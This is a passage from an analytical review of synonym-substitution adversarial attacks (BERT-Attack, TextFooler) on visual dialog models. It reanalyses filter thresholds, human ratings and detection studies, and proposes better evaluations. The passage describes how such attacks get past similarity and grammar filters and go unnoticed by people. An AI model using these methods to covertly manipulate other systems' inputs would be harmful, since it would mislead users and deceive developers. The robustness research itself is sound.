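The attack rejects an altered question if the Universal Sentence Encoder puts its similarity to the original below ε. Yu and Rieser used ε = 0.5 in their main experiments and tried three other values on MCA-I-H. The drops in this table are relative drops:

| ε | Successful attacks (of 2,064) | R@1 after attack | Drop in R@1 | Drop in NDCG | Drop in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
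| 0.1 | 219 (10.6%) | 44.6 | 10.8% | 9.6% | 14.1% |
| 0.3 | 215 (10.4%) | 44.6 | 10.8% | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 198 (9.6%) | 45.2 | 9.6% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| 0.7 | 135 (6.5%) | 47.0 | 6.0% | 6.7% | 15.2% |

Yu and Rieser also print two successful replacements for each threshold:

| ε | Original question | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Is the picture outside? | beyond |
| 0.1 | Are they titled? | untitled |
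| 0.3 | What is the adult doing? | done |
| 0.3 | Is there buildings? | houses |
| 0.5 | Is the fireplace lit? | furnace |
| 0.5 | Is her hair pulled back? | wig |
| 0.7 | Is it a large church? | big |
| 0.7 | What color is the wine? | colour |

Both examples at 0.7 are fair tests of the model, because a person would give the same answer to both versions. Those at 0.5, the standard setting, are much more doubtful, because a furnace is not a fireplace and the question about the wig assumes something the original does not. At 0.3 and 0.1, the questions become ungrammatical or change meaning outright.

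Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 removes only 21 successful attacks, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removes another 63. Yu and Rieser describe the whole reduction as 4.1%, which is its share of all 2,064 questions, but it is 38% of the successful attacks. The standard setting of 0.5 removes few attacks because most altered questions score well above it. Even with a threshold of 0.1, the average similarity was 0.709. Yu and Rieser did not test thresholds above 0.7, so it is unclear how many attacks would survive a stricter check.

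The results for MRR are puzzling. A stricter threshold only takes options away from the attacker, and the damage to R@1 shrinks as expected, but the damage to MRR grows slightly. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.7, R@1 after the attack rises by 2.4 points. If those reference answers had moved up from second place and nothing else had changed, MRR would have risen by 1.2 points:

$$2.4 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1.2$$

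Instead, it fell from 54.8 to 54.1, so the reference answer must have dropped further on other questions.

The stopping rule might explain this. A successful search ends at the first replacement that works, which may move the reference answer down only a place or two, whereas a failed search keeps the most harmful one. A stricter threshold makes more searches fail, so more questions could end up with the most harmful replacement still available. The average number of queries rises from 5.1 to 5.8, which fits longer searches, but confirming the explanation would require comparing the ranks question by question.

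### One changed word in a short question

A similarity threshold has different effects on a six-word question and a long review. Imagine a simple encoder that adds up the vectors of the content words, with all unrelated words at right angles to each other. If the attack replaces one of $n$ content words, and the old and new words have a cosine of $c$, the similarity of the two texts is

$$\frac{(n-1)+c}{n}$$

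| Replacement | Question with 2 content words | Review with 100 content words |
|---|---|---|
| Close synonym ($c = 0.8$) | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Unrelated word ($c = 0$) | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.98 would reject the close synonym in the question but accept the unrelated word in the review. A threshold of 0.7 would work well for the question but be useless for checking a single change in the review. The Universal Sentence Encoder is a neural network that does more than add up word vectors, but the same problem arises whenever one vector summarizes a whole text.

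Similarity scores from text-only attacks also vary with text length. Li and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.86 for BERT-Attack on 215-word film reviews, but 0.40 on the eight-word sentences of SNLI. Part of the difference arises because BERT-Attack replaced 4.4% of the words in the reviews and 12.4% in the short sentences. In a VisDial question, one replacement changes about 17% of the words.

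According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler reduces the problem for long texts by comparing only a 15-word window around the replacement. BERT-Attack compares the complete texts. Both methods compare the whole of a six-word question, since it fits inside the window.

The score for a short question therefore depends heavily on how the encoder compares the original word with its replacement, with little context to show which sense is meant. Chiang and Lee found that the encoder gives opposites much the same scores as synonyms, so this comparison is unreliable. A higher ε removes many bad replacements, but it can also remove good ones and leave some opposites.

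### Grammar checking and the combined cost

For their strictest version, Yu and Rieser added LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules. Some original VisDial questions contain mistakes, such as "Is there buildings?", so a grammar checker should reject an altered question only if it contains a new error. Yu and Rieser do not specify how they handled mistakes in the original questions.

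LanguageTool can catch a wrong verb form, as in "Does the snow appears fresh?", but Chiang and Lee found that it misses many such errors. Replacing "How tall is the man?" with "How big is the man?" should pass the check, because both are good English.

Yu and Rieser switched on three of the filters one after another:

| Version of BERT-Attack | Successful attacks | R@1 after attack | Drop in R@1 | Drop in NDCG | Drop in MRR |
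|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attack | 224 (10.9%) | 44.2 | 11.6% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| With part-of-speech check | 221 (10.7%) | 44.5 | 11.0% | 9.7% | 14.1% |
| With similarity threshold of 0.5 as well | 198 (9.6%) | 45.2 | 9.6% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| With grammar checker as well | 190 (9.2%) | 45.4 | 9.2% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

Together, the three filters remove 34 of the 224 successes (15%), and the similarity threshold accounts for 23 of the 34. The count for each filter applies only to this order. A later filter may appear to remove few successes because earlier ones have already removed the same replacements.

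The raw attack still uses the stop-word list, as do all of Yu and Rieser's experiments except the one that drops it. The list weakens the attack more than the part-of-speech check and the similarity threshold combined. Dropping the list lowers R@1 after the attack from 45.2% to 43.7%, while dropping the other two filters lowers it only to 44.2%. Yu and Rieser give no result for an attack with all three removed.

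The grammar checker removed only eight successful attacks, but it reduced the drop in NDCG from 8.4% to 6.2%. It also lowered the average similarity from 0.748 to 0.714, which is surprising for a stricter version. LanguageTool may have rejected changes such as "appear" to "appears", which are ungrammatical but score very high on similarity because the two words are so close.

The main results for the ten models come from the attack without the grammar checker. The MCA-I-H figures in those results match the third row of the table.

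### Thresholds set by human judgment

Yu and Rieser chose their standard threshold first and asked people about the resulting questions afterwards. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, worked in the opposite order and used human ratings to set the thresholds for attacks on text classifiers. They began with TextFooler and tightened its filters in three steps:

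1. They showed crowd workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From the answers, they set the minimum cosine between the two word vectors to 0.9. They give TextFooler's original value as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues' own paper gives 0.7.
2. With that limit in place, they generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten workers judged each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning.
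3. They added LanguageTool and rejected any replacement that introduced a new error.

The new filters improved the texts. On a five-point scale, agreement that the meaning was unchanged rose from 3.41 to 4.06 for IMDB film reviews and from 3.05 to 3.94 for Yelp reviews. In another test, workers saw a mixture of original and altered sentences from MR, a set of short film reviews, and had to say which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with the stricter version, compared with 50% for guessing.

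But the attack now rarely succeeded. This table gives success rates in percent against a BERT classifier. For each of the last three columns, Morris and colleagues removed one of the strict filters and kept the other two. The text lengths come from Jin and colleagues.

| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler | All strict filters | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
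| IMDB | 215 | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 152 | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 20 | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 8 | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |

In relative terms, the success rate fell by 84% to 94% on these four datasets. It fell far less on MCA-I-H, by 15% with the three filters together and by 38% when ε was raised from 0.1 to 0.7.

This contrast probably arises because Yu and Rieser's filters were much looser. Text length can't explain it, because SNLI sentences are nearly as short as VisDial questions and the attack on them still lost 92% of its success. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, the word threshold was the most important filter by a wide margin, and BERT-Attack has no equivalent. The sentence thresholds, 0.98 and 0.7, also differ, but they are not on the same scale because Morris and colleagues used a BERT-based encoder trained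 to judge similarity instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder.

The attacks also had very different initial success rates. TextFooler fooled the text classifiers at least 85% of the time, so most of its successes may have depended on poor replacements. The raw attack on MCA-I-H succeeded on only 10.9% of questions, and many of those successes would pass almost any filter. About a third of the 198 successes at the standard setting (about 69 questions) swap American and British spellings. If all of these survived at ε = 0.7, they would make up half of the 135 remaining successes. A word threshold of 0.9 might remove most of the other half, but nobody has tested this on a visual dialog model.

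Filters can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than other researchers had reported for GeneticAttack, an earlier method that uses a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches with the same filters on MR, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser filters. On visual dialog, TextFooler lowered R@1 more than BERT-Attack did, even though TextFooler has the additional word threshold, so looser limits on word similarity cannot explain its lead.

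The comparison between models with and without dialog history also depends on the filters. Yu and Rieser attacked all ten models at ε = 0.5, where "wig" can replace "hair", and tested stricter settings only on MCA-I-H. History might help mainly when a replacement is poor, because the model can then use the caption to work out what the question was about. Attacking MCA-I at ε = 0.7 as well would show whether history still makes a difference when the replacements are closer synonyms.

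## Whether people notice the change and whether the new words are synonyms

Automatic filters can only approximate what a person would accept, so Yu and Rieser had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 198 altered questions. Three workers judged each question on its meaning, grammar and whether the original answer still held. Yu and Rieser describe the 198 as a random sample, but BERT-Attack had exactly 198 successes on MCA-I-H at the standard setting, so the workers probably rated all of them.

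### What the workers judged

Workers rated how close the new question was in meaning to the old one, from 1 ("One text means something completely different") to 4 ("They have exactly the same meaning"). The average was 3.56 when they did not see the image. The instructions gave "stores" and "retailers" as an example of a 3, a slight difference in meaning, so by Yu and Rieser's own standard the swap that opens their paper does not use an exact synonym.

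Under the same instructions, a 4 applied "pretty much only" to British and American spelling. About 35% of the 198 pairs are of this kind. If they all received a 4, the other pairs averaged 3.33, so at least a third of the ratings for those pairs must also have been 4s. Workers evidently gave 4s more often than the instructions called for.

To judge grammar, workers saw only the altered question and rated it from 1 (not understandable) to 5 (perfect). The average was 4.429, where a 4 means the question has one or two minor errors but is still easy to understand. Yu and Rieser report no ratings for the original questions, which also contain mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the 0.57-point gap from a perfect score the attack caused.

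In the third task, workers saw the image, the altered question and the original answer, and decided whether the answer was correct or reasonable. Yu and Rieser summarize the results in two ways, by majority vote and by averaging all the ratings. The number of questions in this table follows from the percentages:

| Judgment of the original answer | Majority vote | Questions | All ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
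| Still correct | 86.4% | 171 | 82.0% |
| Incorrect | 8.1% | 16 | 9.6% |
| Unsure | 5.5% | 11 | 8.4% |

The original answer therefore remained correct in about 171 of the 198 attacks, and in the other 27 the model may have been right to change its answer. If these 27 are spread evenly over the questions that the model originally got right, valid attacks account for a fall in R@1 of about 4.1 points instead of 4.8.

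This correction is rough because nobody asked the workers whether the answer fitted the original question. VisDial answers come from a live chat between two strangers, and workers would probably have judged some of them incorrect even for the original question. Some of the 16 "incorrect" verdicts may be for such answers.

The workers also couldn't see the earlier conversation, and they had instructions to choose "unsure" if a question was ambiguous. A valid attack could therefore have looked doubtful just because the question contained a pronoun. But "reasonable" is a lenient standard, and a worker might accept an answer that is only roughly right.

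It's also unclear who the workers were. Yu and Rieser left the questions about recruitment, pay and the workers' backgrounds unanswered in the checklist published with the paper. The workers' nationality could matter, because an American and a British worker may react differently to "colour".

### What kinds of words replaced the originals

Yu and Rieser sorted the successful attacks by hand into five types. The counts below again follow from the percentages:

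| Type of replacement | Share | Questions | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American English ("color", "colour") | 34.9% | 69 | 4.923 |
| Synonyms and near-synonyms | 34.3% | 68 | 4.417 |
| Singular and plural | 19.7% | 39 | 3.974 |
| Comparatives and superlatives ("great", "greatest") | 4.0% | 8 | 4.208 |
| Others, such as "sunny" and "sun" or "eat" and "ate" | 7.1% | 14 | 3.452 |

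The five grammar scores, weighted by their shares, average 4.429, the same as the overall score. This is evidence that the workers rated the same 198 attacks that the table classifies.

Only about a third of the attacks, 68 in all, replace a word with a synonym or near-synonym in the ordinary sense. They amount to 3.3% of the 2,064 questions that Yu and Rieser use as their base. A few more may belong in this group, since the preprint lists "bathroom" and "restroom" under British and American English, and these are different words, not different spellings. Yu and Rieser acknowledge in a footnote that not all the substitutions are synonyms, and say they kept the name "synonym-based" because earlier work used it.

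The 3.3% probably still includes some bad replacements. Yu and Rieser do not break down by type the 27 attacks that failed the answer test. If all 27 were among the 68 synonym swaps, only 41 valid swaps would remain, or 2.0% of the questions. The true figure is probably between 2.0% and 3.3%, because changing a word to its plural can also change the answer. The workers' instructions give the example of "Is the dog a Cocker Spaniel?" and the same question with "dogs", which differ in meaning if the picture shows several dogs.

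The many spelling changes also make the overall result look better than it would for other replacements. If all 69 British and American pairs kept their answers, as one would expect, then 102 of the other 129 attacks (79%) did too. About one in five of those 129 would fail the requirement that people still accept the original answer.

The spelling results still matter, because a model that fails on "colour" has a defect in handling spelling. But the evidence on how well the model understands synonyms comes from the 68 synonym attacks.

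### An attack can be valid and still be obvious

Yu and Rieser conclude from the answer judgments that synonym attacks "mostly remain undetected by humans". But the workers judged meaning, grammar and answers, and were not asked whether a question looked tampered with.

Yu and Rieser's definition of label consistency confuses whether people notice a change with whether the correct answer stays the same. They write that an altered text should stay unnoticed, "i.e. the human still assigns the correct label". "Does the snow appears fresh?" has the same answer as the original question, but most readers would notice the wrong verb form. Replacing "Are they indoors?" with "Are they outdoors?" reverses the correct answer, but a reader would suspect nothing because the new question sounds natural.

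Morris and colleagues, whom Yu and Rieser credit for their requirements, treat keeping the meaning and avoiding notice as separate requirements. The altered text must keep the same meaning, be grammatical, change only a limited number of characters, and appear unmodified, which they call non-suspicion. One TextFooler attack in their paper changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is grammatical and still praise, but hardly anyone would write it.

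Yu and Rieser also make statements that are hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They list among their contributions the finding that human evaluators "are able to identify an attack" from the text and the image. In their ethics statement, they add that the most effective attacks are the easiest for people to detect. That seems plausible, since looser filters let more attacks succeed and produced stranger questions, but confirming it would also require a detection test.

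Detection matters when an attacker alters other people's questions, because the attacker needs the changes to go unnoticed. When users type "colour" or "retailers" themselves, there is no tampering to notice. The only issue is whether the model should have given the same answer, so the answer judgments are the right measure of these natural failures.

### How often people notice altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested validity and detection separately. They applied nine word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each of the 378 participants read five altered and five original reviews in mixed order and never saw both versions of the same review. For each review, participants decided whether it was positive or negative and whether a person had written it or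 a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.

Participants then received four more altered reviews, together with the exact number of changed words, and had to find them. The last two columns show the share of changed words that they found:

| Texts | Intended label | Called computer-altered | Words found, number unknown | Words found, number known |
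|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 52.4% |

TextFooler is the clearest example of an attack that preserves the label but still arouses suspicion. People labeled the reviews it altered almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet they suspected a computer's involvement in 61.5% of cases, nearly three times the rate for unaltered reviews. If Dyrmishi and colleagues had asked only about the label, as Yu and Rieser asked only about the answers, they could have concluded that TextFooler goes undetected.

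The 21.4% for original reviews matters for interpreting the other figures, because people who know that some texts are altered will also suspect unaltered ones. With equal numbers of altered and original reviews, participants would be right about 69% of the time. That is close to Morris and colleagues' result for TextFooler, and people would still accept many altered texts as genuine.

Participants called a text computer-altered in 25.5% of cases when they found its meaning very clear and in 86.8% when they found it unclear. Suspicion also rose with the share of changed words, but the accuracy of the labels did not depend on that share.

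Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that texts with perceived grammar errors aroused less suspicion than texts without them (44.6% compared with 73.0%). They may have swapped the two figures. Their questionnaire asks whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that the participant found no error, and they list 44.6% under "yes".

Reversing the labels would also explain two other odd results in the same study. Participants seemed to report fewer errors as an attack changed more words, although an automatic grammar checker found more errors. BERT-Attack appeared to have the fewest errors of all nine attacks when participants read the altered text alone, but the most new errors when they compared it with the original.

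If this reading is correct, bad grammar does make people suspicious. The easiest VisDial attacks to spot would then be the changes between singular and plural and the mixed group at the bottom of Yu and Rieser's table. These two types make up 53 of the 198 attacks, and each has an average grammar score below 4. The British spellings, which average 4.923, would be among the hardest to spot.

### A detection test for visual dialog

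A detection test for VisDial could follow the design of Dyrmishi and colleagues with a few changes. Participants would see altered and untouched questions in random order, never both versions of the same question, and would decide whether a person wrote each one or a program changed it. The test needs the untouched questions because their own errors might also look like a program's changes.

Raters should see each question with its image, caption and earlier rounds, because a word that looks normal alone can be strange in context. "Is the furnace lit?" seems ordinary unless the rater can see that the image shows a living room with a fireplace. Similarly, a switch from "color" to "colour" may stand out only if the same person wrote "color" two rounds earlier. Yu and Rieser's grammar raters saw single questions, so they could not have noticed either problem.

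Morris and colleagues suggest passing a text if the share of judges who call it computer-altered is below a chosen limit. In visual dialog, that limit should account for how often people suspect unaltered questions. If they suspect 20% of unaltered questions and 25% of altered ones, the attack is barely noticeable.

Such a test would not have cost much more than the study that Yu and Rieser ran. With 198 altered and 198 untouched questions and three judges for each, there would be 594 verdicts of each kind. The standard error of the difference between the two suspicion rates would be at most

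$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{594} + \frac{0.25}{594}} \approx 0.029$$

A difference of six percentage points would be about twice the standard error. The real uncertainty would be somewhat larger because three verdicts on the same question are not fully independent. An effect as large as the 39 points that Dyrmishi and colleagues found would still be easy to detect.

People will find more tampering when they are looking for it. A second group could therefore just answer the questions and afterwards report anything that seemed odd, which would be closer to how a developer skims a log of conversations. The person who typed the question is harder to fool, because someone who typed "stores" and sees "retailers" on the screen can compare it with what they remember writing.

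### How many candidate words are synonyms

The human study covers only the replacements that survived the filters and changed the model's answer. Chiang and Lee examined the candidates available to an attack. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in attacks on 7,600 news texts, they generated 30 candidates with each of several methods. They then sorted the candidates with WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of an English word.

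The table shows the average number of candidates of each kind, out of 30:

| Source of the candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Opposite | Other form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

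For most attacked words, neither counter-fitted vectors nor BERT offers a synonym in the right sense. The counter-fitted vectors, which TextFooler uses, provide one for every four or five words. BERT provides one for every twelve or so words if the attacker hides the original word, and one for every seven if the word stays visible, as it does in BERT-Attack according to Li and colleagues.

These counts are probably too low, for two reasons. First, a program decided which sense each word had, and it will sometimes have chosen the wrong one. But even if we accept synonyms in any sense, the counter-fitted vectors yield only 1.23 out of 30. Second, WordNet defines synonyms strictly. It does not treat "animals" as a synonym of "pets", because "animals" is a broader category, although a question may well have the same answer with either word for a given picture. Chiang and Lee did not ask people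 to judge the last column, but they describe most of its words as unrelated to the original.

Taking candidate words from a dictionary doesn't ensure that they are synonyms in context. Chiang and Lee also checked PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet's synonyms without considering which sense of a word applies. Of 26,600 replacements, only about 20% matched the sense used in the text, and 75% matched a different sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent advises against a trip, but not in "I highly recommend it".

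The VisDial replacements look much better than these candidate lists, because 69% are synonyms, near-synonyms or British/American variants. The filters and trying the most similar candidate first probably explain part of the difference. Yu and Rieser's category is also broader, because it includes near-synonyms, which they judged by hand.

### What the filters let through

Chiang and Lee went on to test whether the usual filters can tell a real synonym from a bad replacement. They measured how well a minimum similarity between word vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from each other kind of word, using the area under the precision-recall curve, a score on which they put perfect separation at 1.0 and guessing at 0.5:

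| Kind of word to reject | Score |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter removes opposites and unrelated words well, but it is not much better than guessing at rejecting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. For other forms of the same word, the score is below 0.5 because "house" and "houses" tend to be closer together than two real synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore favors plurals and verbs with changed endings over the synonyms the filter is meant to keep.

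The sentence encoder has a similar bias. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text and compared the original and new versions within a 15-word window. Similarity scores were highest when the replacements were other forms of the same word. Even when the replacements were random common words, the score generally stayed above 0.80, and many attacks set their minimum at 0.85 or lower.

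To test the grammar checker LanguageTool, they took 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while participants thought that the attack had introduced new errors in 40.6%.

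These weaknesses would help explain why almost a quarter of the successful VisDial attacks only change a word between singular and plural or between forms such as "great" and "greatest".

### Does criticism from long texts apply to short questions?

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful synonym attacks on a BERT classifier do not preserve the meaning of the text. They tested four attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on classifying news by topic and reviews by sentiment.

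Crowd workers saw 100 replacements from each attack, each in a short stretch of surrounding text, and rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). TextFooler's replacements averaged 3.47 and BERT-Attack's averaged 2.55. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 7% of BERT-Attack's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

The estimate of 96% to 99% comes from a further step. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the probability that an attack changes $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is roughly

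$$\sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

The share shrinks quickly as the number of changed words grows. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average news text, according to Chiang and Lee, but attacks on VisDial change about one word per question. The next table applies the formula to different numbers of changed words. Its last row uses the share of VisDial attacks that kept their answer, which is a different and easier standard than keeping the meaning:

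| Acceptable single replacements | One word changed | Three words | Nine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (BERT-Attack, Hauser and colleagues) | 7% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 24% (TextFooler, Hauser and colleagues) | 24% | 1.4% | almost 0% |
| 86.4% (BERT-Attack, Yu and Rieser) | 86.4% | 64% | 27% |

So even with replacements as good as those in VisDial, most nine-word attacks would fail this standard, and the 96% to 99% figures should not be applied to one-word changes. But the ratings of single replacements are still a serious concern, since 7% is far below 86.4%.

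Hauser and colleagues ran BERT-Attack with a similarity threshold of 0.2, while Yu and Rieser used 0.5 and added a part-of-speech check. A third of Yu and Rieser's successful attacks swapped British and American variants, which hardly anyone would reject.

The wording of the task also matters. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the change because they expect people to call two long texts similar if only a few words differ, since few readers check the details. In a trial run, many workers still agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning and placed test pairs among the real ones to catch careless workers. Yu and Rieser mention no test pairs, so some of their high ratings may come from workers who clicked through quickly. But their workers should overlook fewer changes, since one different word is easy to find in a six-word question.

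It's hard to predict from the results for reviews how often people would notice a replaced word in a short question. A reader has only one chance to notice a single replacement, and the attacks on reviews aroused less suspicion when they changed fewer words. But one word in six is a large share of the text, and a short question has few other words to distract from it.

Short questions are probably at a disadvantage when it comes to keeping the right answer, because their meaning can depend on a single word, while a film review contains many signs of the writer's opinion. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), up to 93% of TextFooler's altered film reviews kept their original sentiment in the eyes of crowd workers. (The same study had people write word substitutions for the reviews themselves, and the results were about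 as natural and grammatical as those of the programs. Some awkwardness may be unavoidable when one can only swap single words.)

TextFooler did worse on QQP, a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. In *AdvExpander*'s (2020) human evaluation, workers correctly labelled only 71.5% of the pairs TextFooler had altered, mainly because of poor synonyms. In one pair, "mechanical engineer" became "mechanised engineer".

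Visual dialog questions are short too, but they come with a picture, which can make an imprecise synonym harmless. Replacing "pets" with "animals" in "Are there any pets in the photo?" changes the question's meaning, but if the photo shows an empty street, the right answer to both versions is "no". If it shows a wild elephant, the right answer changes from "no" to "yes".

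## What the image adds to robustness and to the meaning of a word

The image gives the model a second source of evidence, so a model that misreads one word may still get the answer right. Whether a synonym attack is fair also depends partly on the image, because two words can be interchangeable for one picture but not for another.

### The image as evidence

MCA-H receives the question and the dialog history, and MCA-I-H receives the image as well. Comparing them is the most direct way to see what the image contributes. The last four columns give the relative drops that Yu and Rieser measured:

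| Score | MCA-H before | MCA-I-H before | BERT-Attack, MCA-H | BERT-Attack, MCA-I-H | TextFooler, MCA-H | TextFooler, MCA-I-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 12.9% | 9.6% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| R@5 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 12.4% | 14.6% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| R@10 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 11.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 10.5% |
| MRR | 60.0 | 63.8 | 14.8% | 14.4% | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| NDCG | 52.2 | 59.6 | 7.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 9.9% |

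The image helps most on R@1 under BERT-Attack, where it cuts the relative drop from 12.9% to 9.6%. But the model with the image has the smaller drop in only three of the ten comparisons. Under TextFooler, the two models lose almost the same number of points from R@1 (6.8 and 6.9), and MCA-I-H has the smaller relative drop only because it started higher.

Even the difference under BERT-Attack may be due to chance. MCA-H loses 5.9 points and MCA-I-H loses 4.8, a difference of about 23 questions out of 2,064. If the losses are independent random counts, the standard error of that difference is about 15 questions.

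The image improves the model's performance, both before and after the attacks. MCA-I-H scores higher than MCA-H on all five measures after either attack. Its NDCG after BERT-Attack (54.6) is even higher than MCA-H's before the attack (52.2).

Yu and Rieser write that visual information brings "very little gain for performance and robustness (around 5%)" and give this as one reason for attacking only text. They don't explain how they got 5%. It roughly matches the image's gain in R@1, which is 4.1 points before BERT-Attack and 5.2 points after it, but not the gain in NDCG, which is 7.4 points, or 14% of MCA-H's score.

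The statement looks odder still beside the effect of dialog history:

| Input added | R@1 before attack | NDCG before attack | Drop in R@1, BERT-Attack | Drop in R@1, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (MCA-H to MCA-I-H) | +4.1 | +7.4 | 12.9% to 9.6% | 14.8% to 13.8% |
| History (MCA-I to MCA-I-H) | +3.4 | −1.9 | 18.0% to 9.6% | 22.5% to 13.8% |

By these figures, the image improves performance more than history does, but it improves robustness much less. So "very little gain" fairly describes the image's effect on robustness, but not on performance.

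Models other than the MCA models also lose NDCG with history. In *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, a model that used both the image and the history scored lower on NDCG and higher on the other measures as it received more rounds of history. The image-only model had the highest NDCG. The paper treats NDCG as a sign of how well a model generalizes and the other measures as signs of precision. An image supports every answer that is true of the scene, while history also gives clues to how the particular answerer phrases things.

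The image may protect so little against a changed question because MCA models use the question to decide which image regions matter. If a model can't process "residence" correctly, it may not attend to the white house in the picture. A caption that mentions a house could be easier to use, because it contains a familiar word for the same object. This explanation would fit the history attacks, which left the question intact and raised perplexity less for MCA-I-H than for MCA-H.

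A direct test would record the attention weights before and after each successful substitution. If the weights move away from the house, the model has failed to find the evidence. If they stay on the house and the answer still changes, the failure comes later. (A pixel attack, such as those that Kang and colleagues and Yu, Cheng and Chu tried, damages the evidence itself and so could not answer this question.)

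### A furnace in the living room

The image also settles what a word refers to. One of the successful attacks changed "Is the fireplace lit?" to "Is the furnace lit?" for a picture of a living room. When Yu and Rieser asked crowd workers to compare the two questions, the average rating on the four-point scale was 2.33 without the picture and 1.67 with it.

Without a picture, "furnace" could mean almost anything with a fire in it. A reader who sees a living room knows the original question is about an open hearth, and that "furnace" would mean a heating unit elsewhere in the house.

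The example is plausible but rests on very few ratings. Three workers judged each question, so 2.33 is a total of seven points and 1.67 a total of five. One worker rating two steps lower would account for the difference. It is unclear whether the same three people gave both sets of ratings.

The wording of the scale also complicates the ratings. In the Yu and Rieser preprint, a 2 indicates that one text "means something different, dependent on the context". That option suits a worker who has no picture and can't tell which object the question is about. With the picture, the same worker has a reason to choose another rating, even if their understanding of the two words hasn't changed.

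Over all 198 attacks, the average rating was 3.564 without the image and 3.518 with it. Yu and Rieser take this to indicate that visual context can change similarity ratings. They report no significance test or standard deviations, but the averages allow a rough check. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average near 3.5 requires at least a mix of 3s and 4s, and the standard deviation can't be much below 0.5. If the 594 ratings in each condition are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is at least 0.029. The observed difference of 0.046 is at most 1.6 times this, which is below the usual threshold for significance. A paired test, which compares the two ratings of each question, could be more sensitive because it removes the large differences between questions, but it would need the individual ratings.

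The image may still be important even though the average fall is small. About 69 of the 198 pairs differ only in British and American usage, such as "color" and "colour", which mean the same thing whatever the picture shows. If the ratings for those pairs stayed the same, the average fall for the other 129 was about 0.07. A picture can also make two words more or less alike in meaning, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

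Replacing "planes" with "aircraft" in "How many planes are there?" doesn't change the answer for a photo of three jets, but it does if the photo also shows a helicopter.

Chu, Otani and Nakashima (2018), in *iParaphrasing*, call such harmless cases visually grounded paraphrases, which they define as different phrases that describe the same visual concept in an image. By that definition, "planes" and "aircraft" are paraphrases in the first photo but not in the second.

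In their preprint, Yu and Rieser acknowledge that the effect was relatively small and suggest a more focused evaluation with contrast sets, groups of test items that differ in one controlled respect. The planes and aircraft example would make a suitable item. Raters would see the same two questions with each photo, so any difference in ratings between photos would come from the picture. A study with a few dozen such pairs would be more informative than one in which a third of the items are spelling changes.

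### Word vectors that learn from pictures

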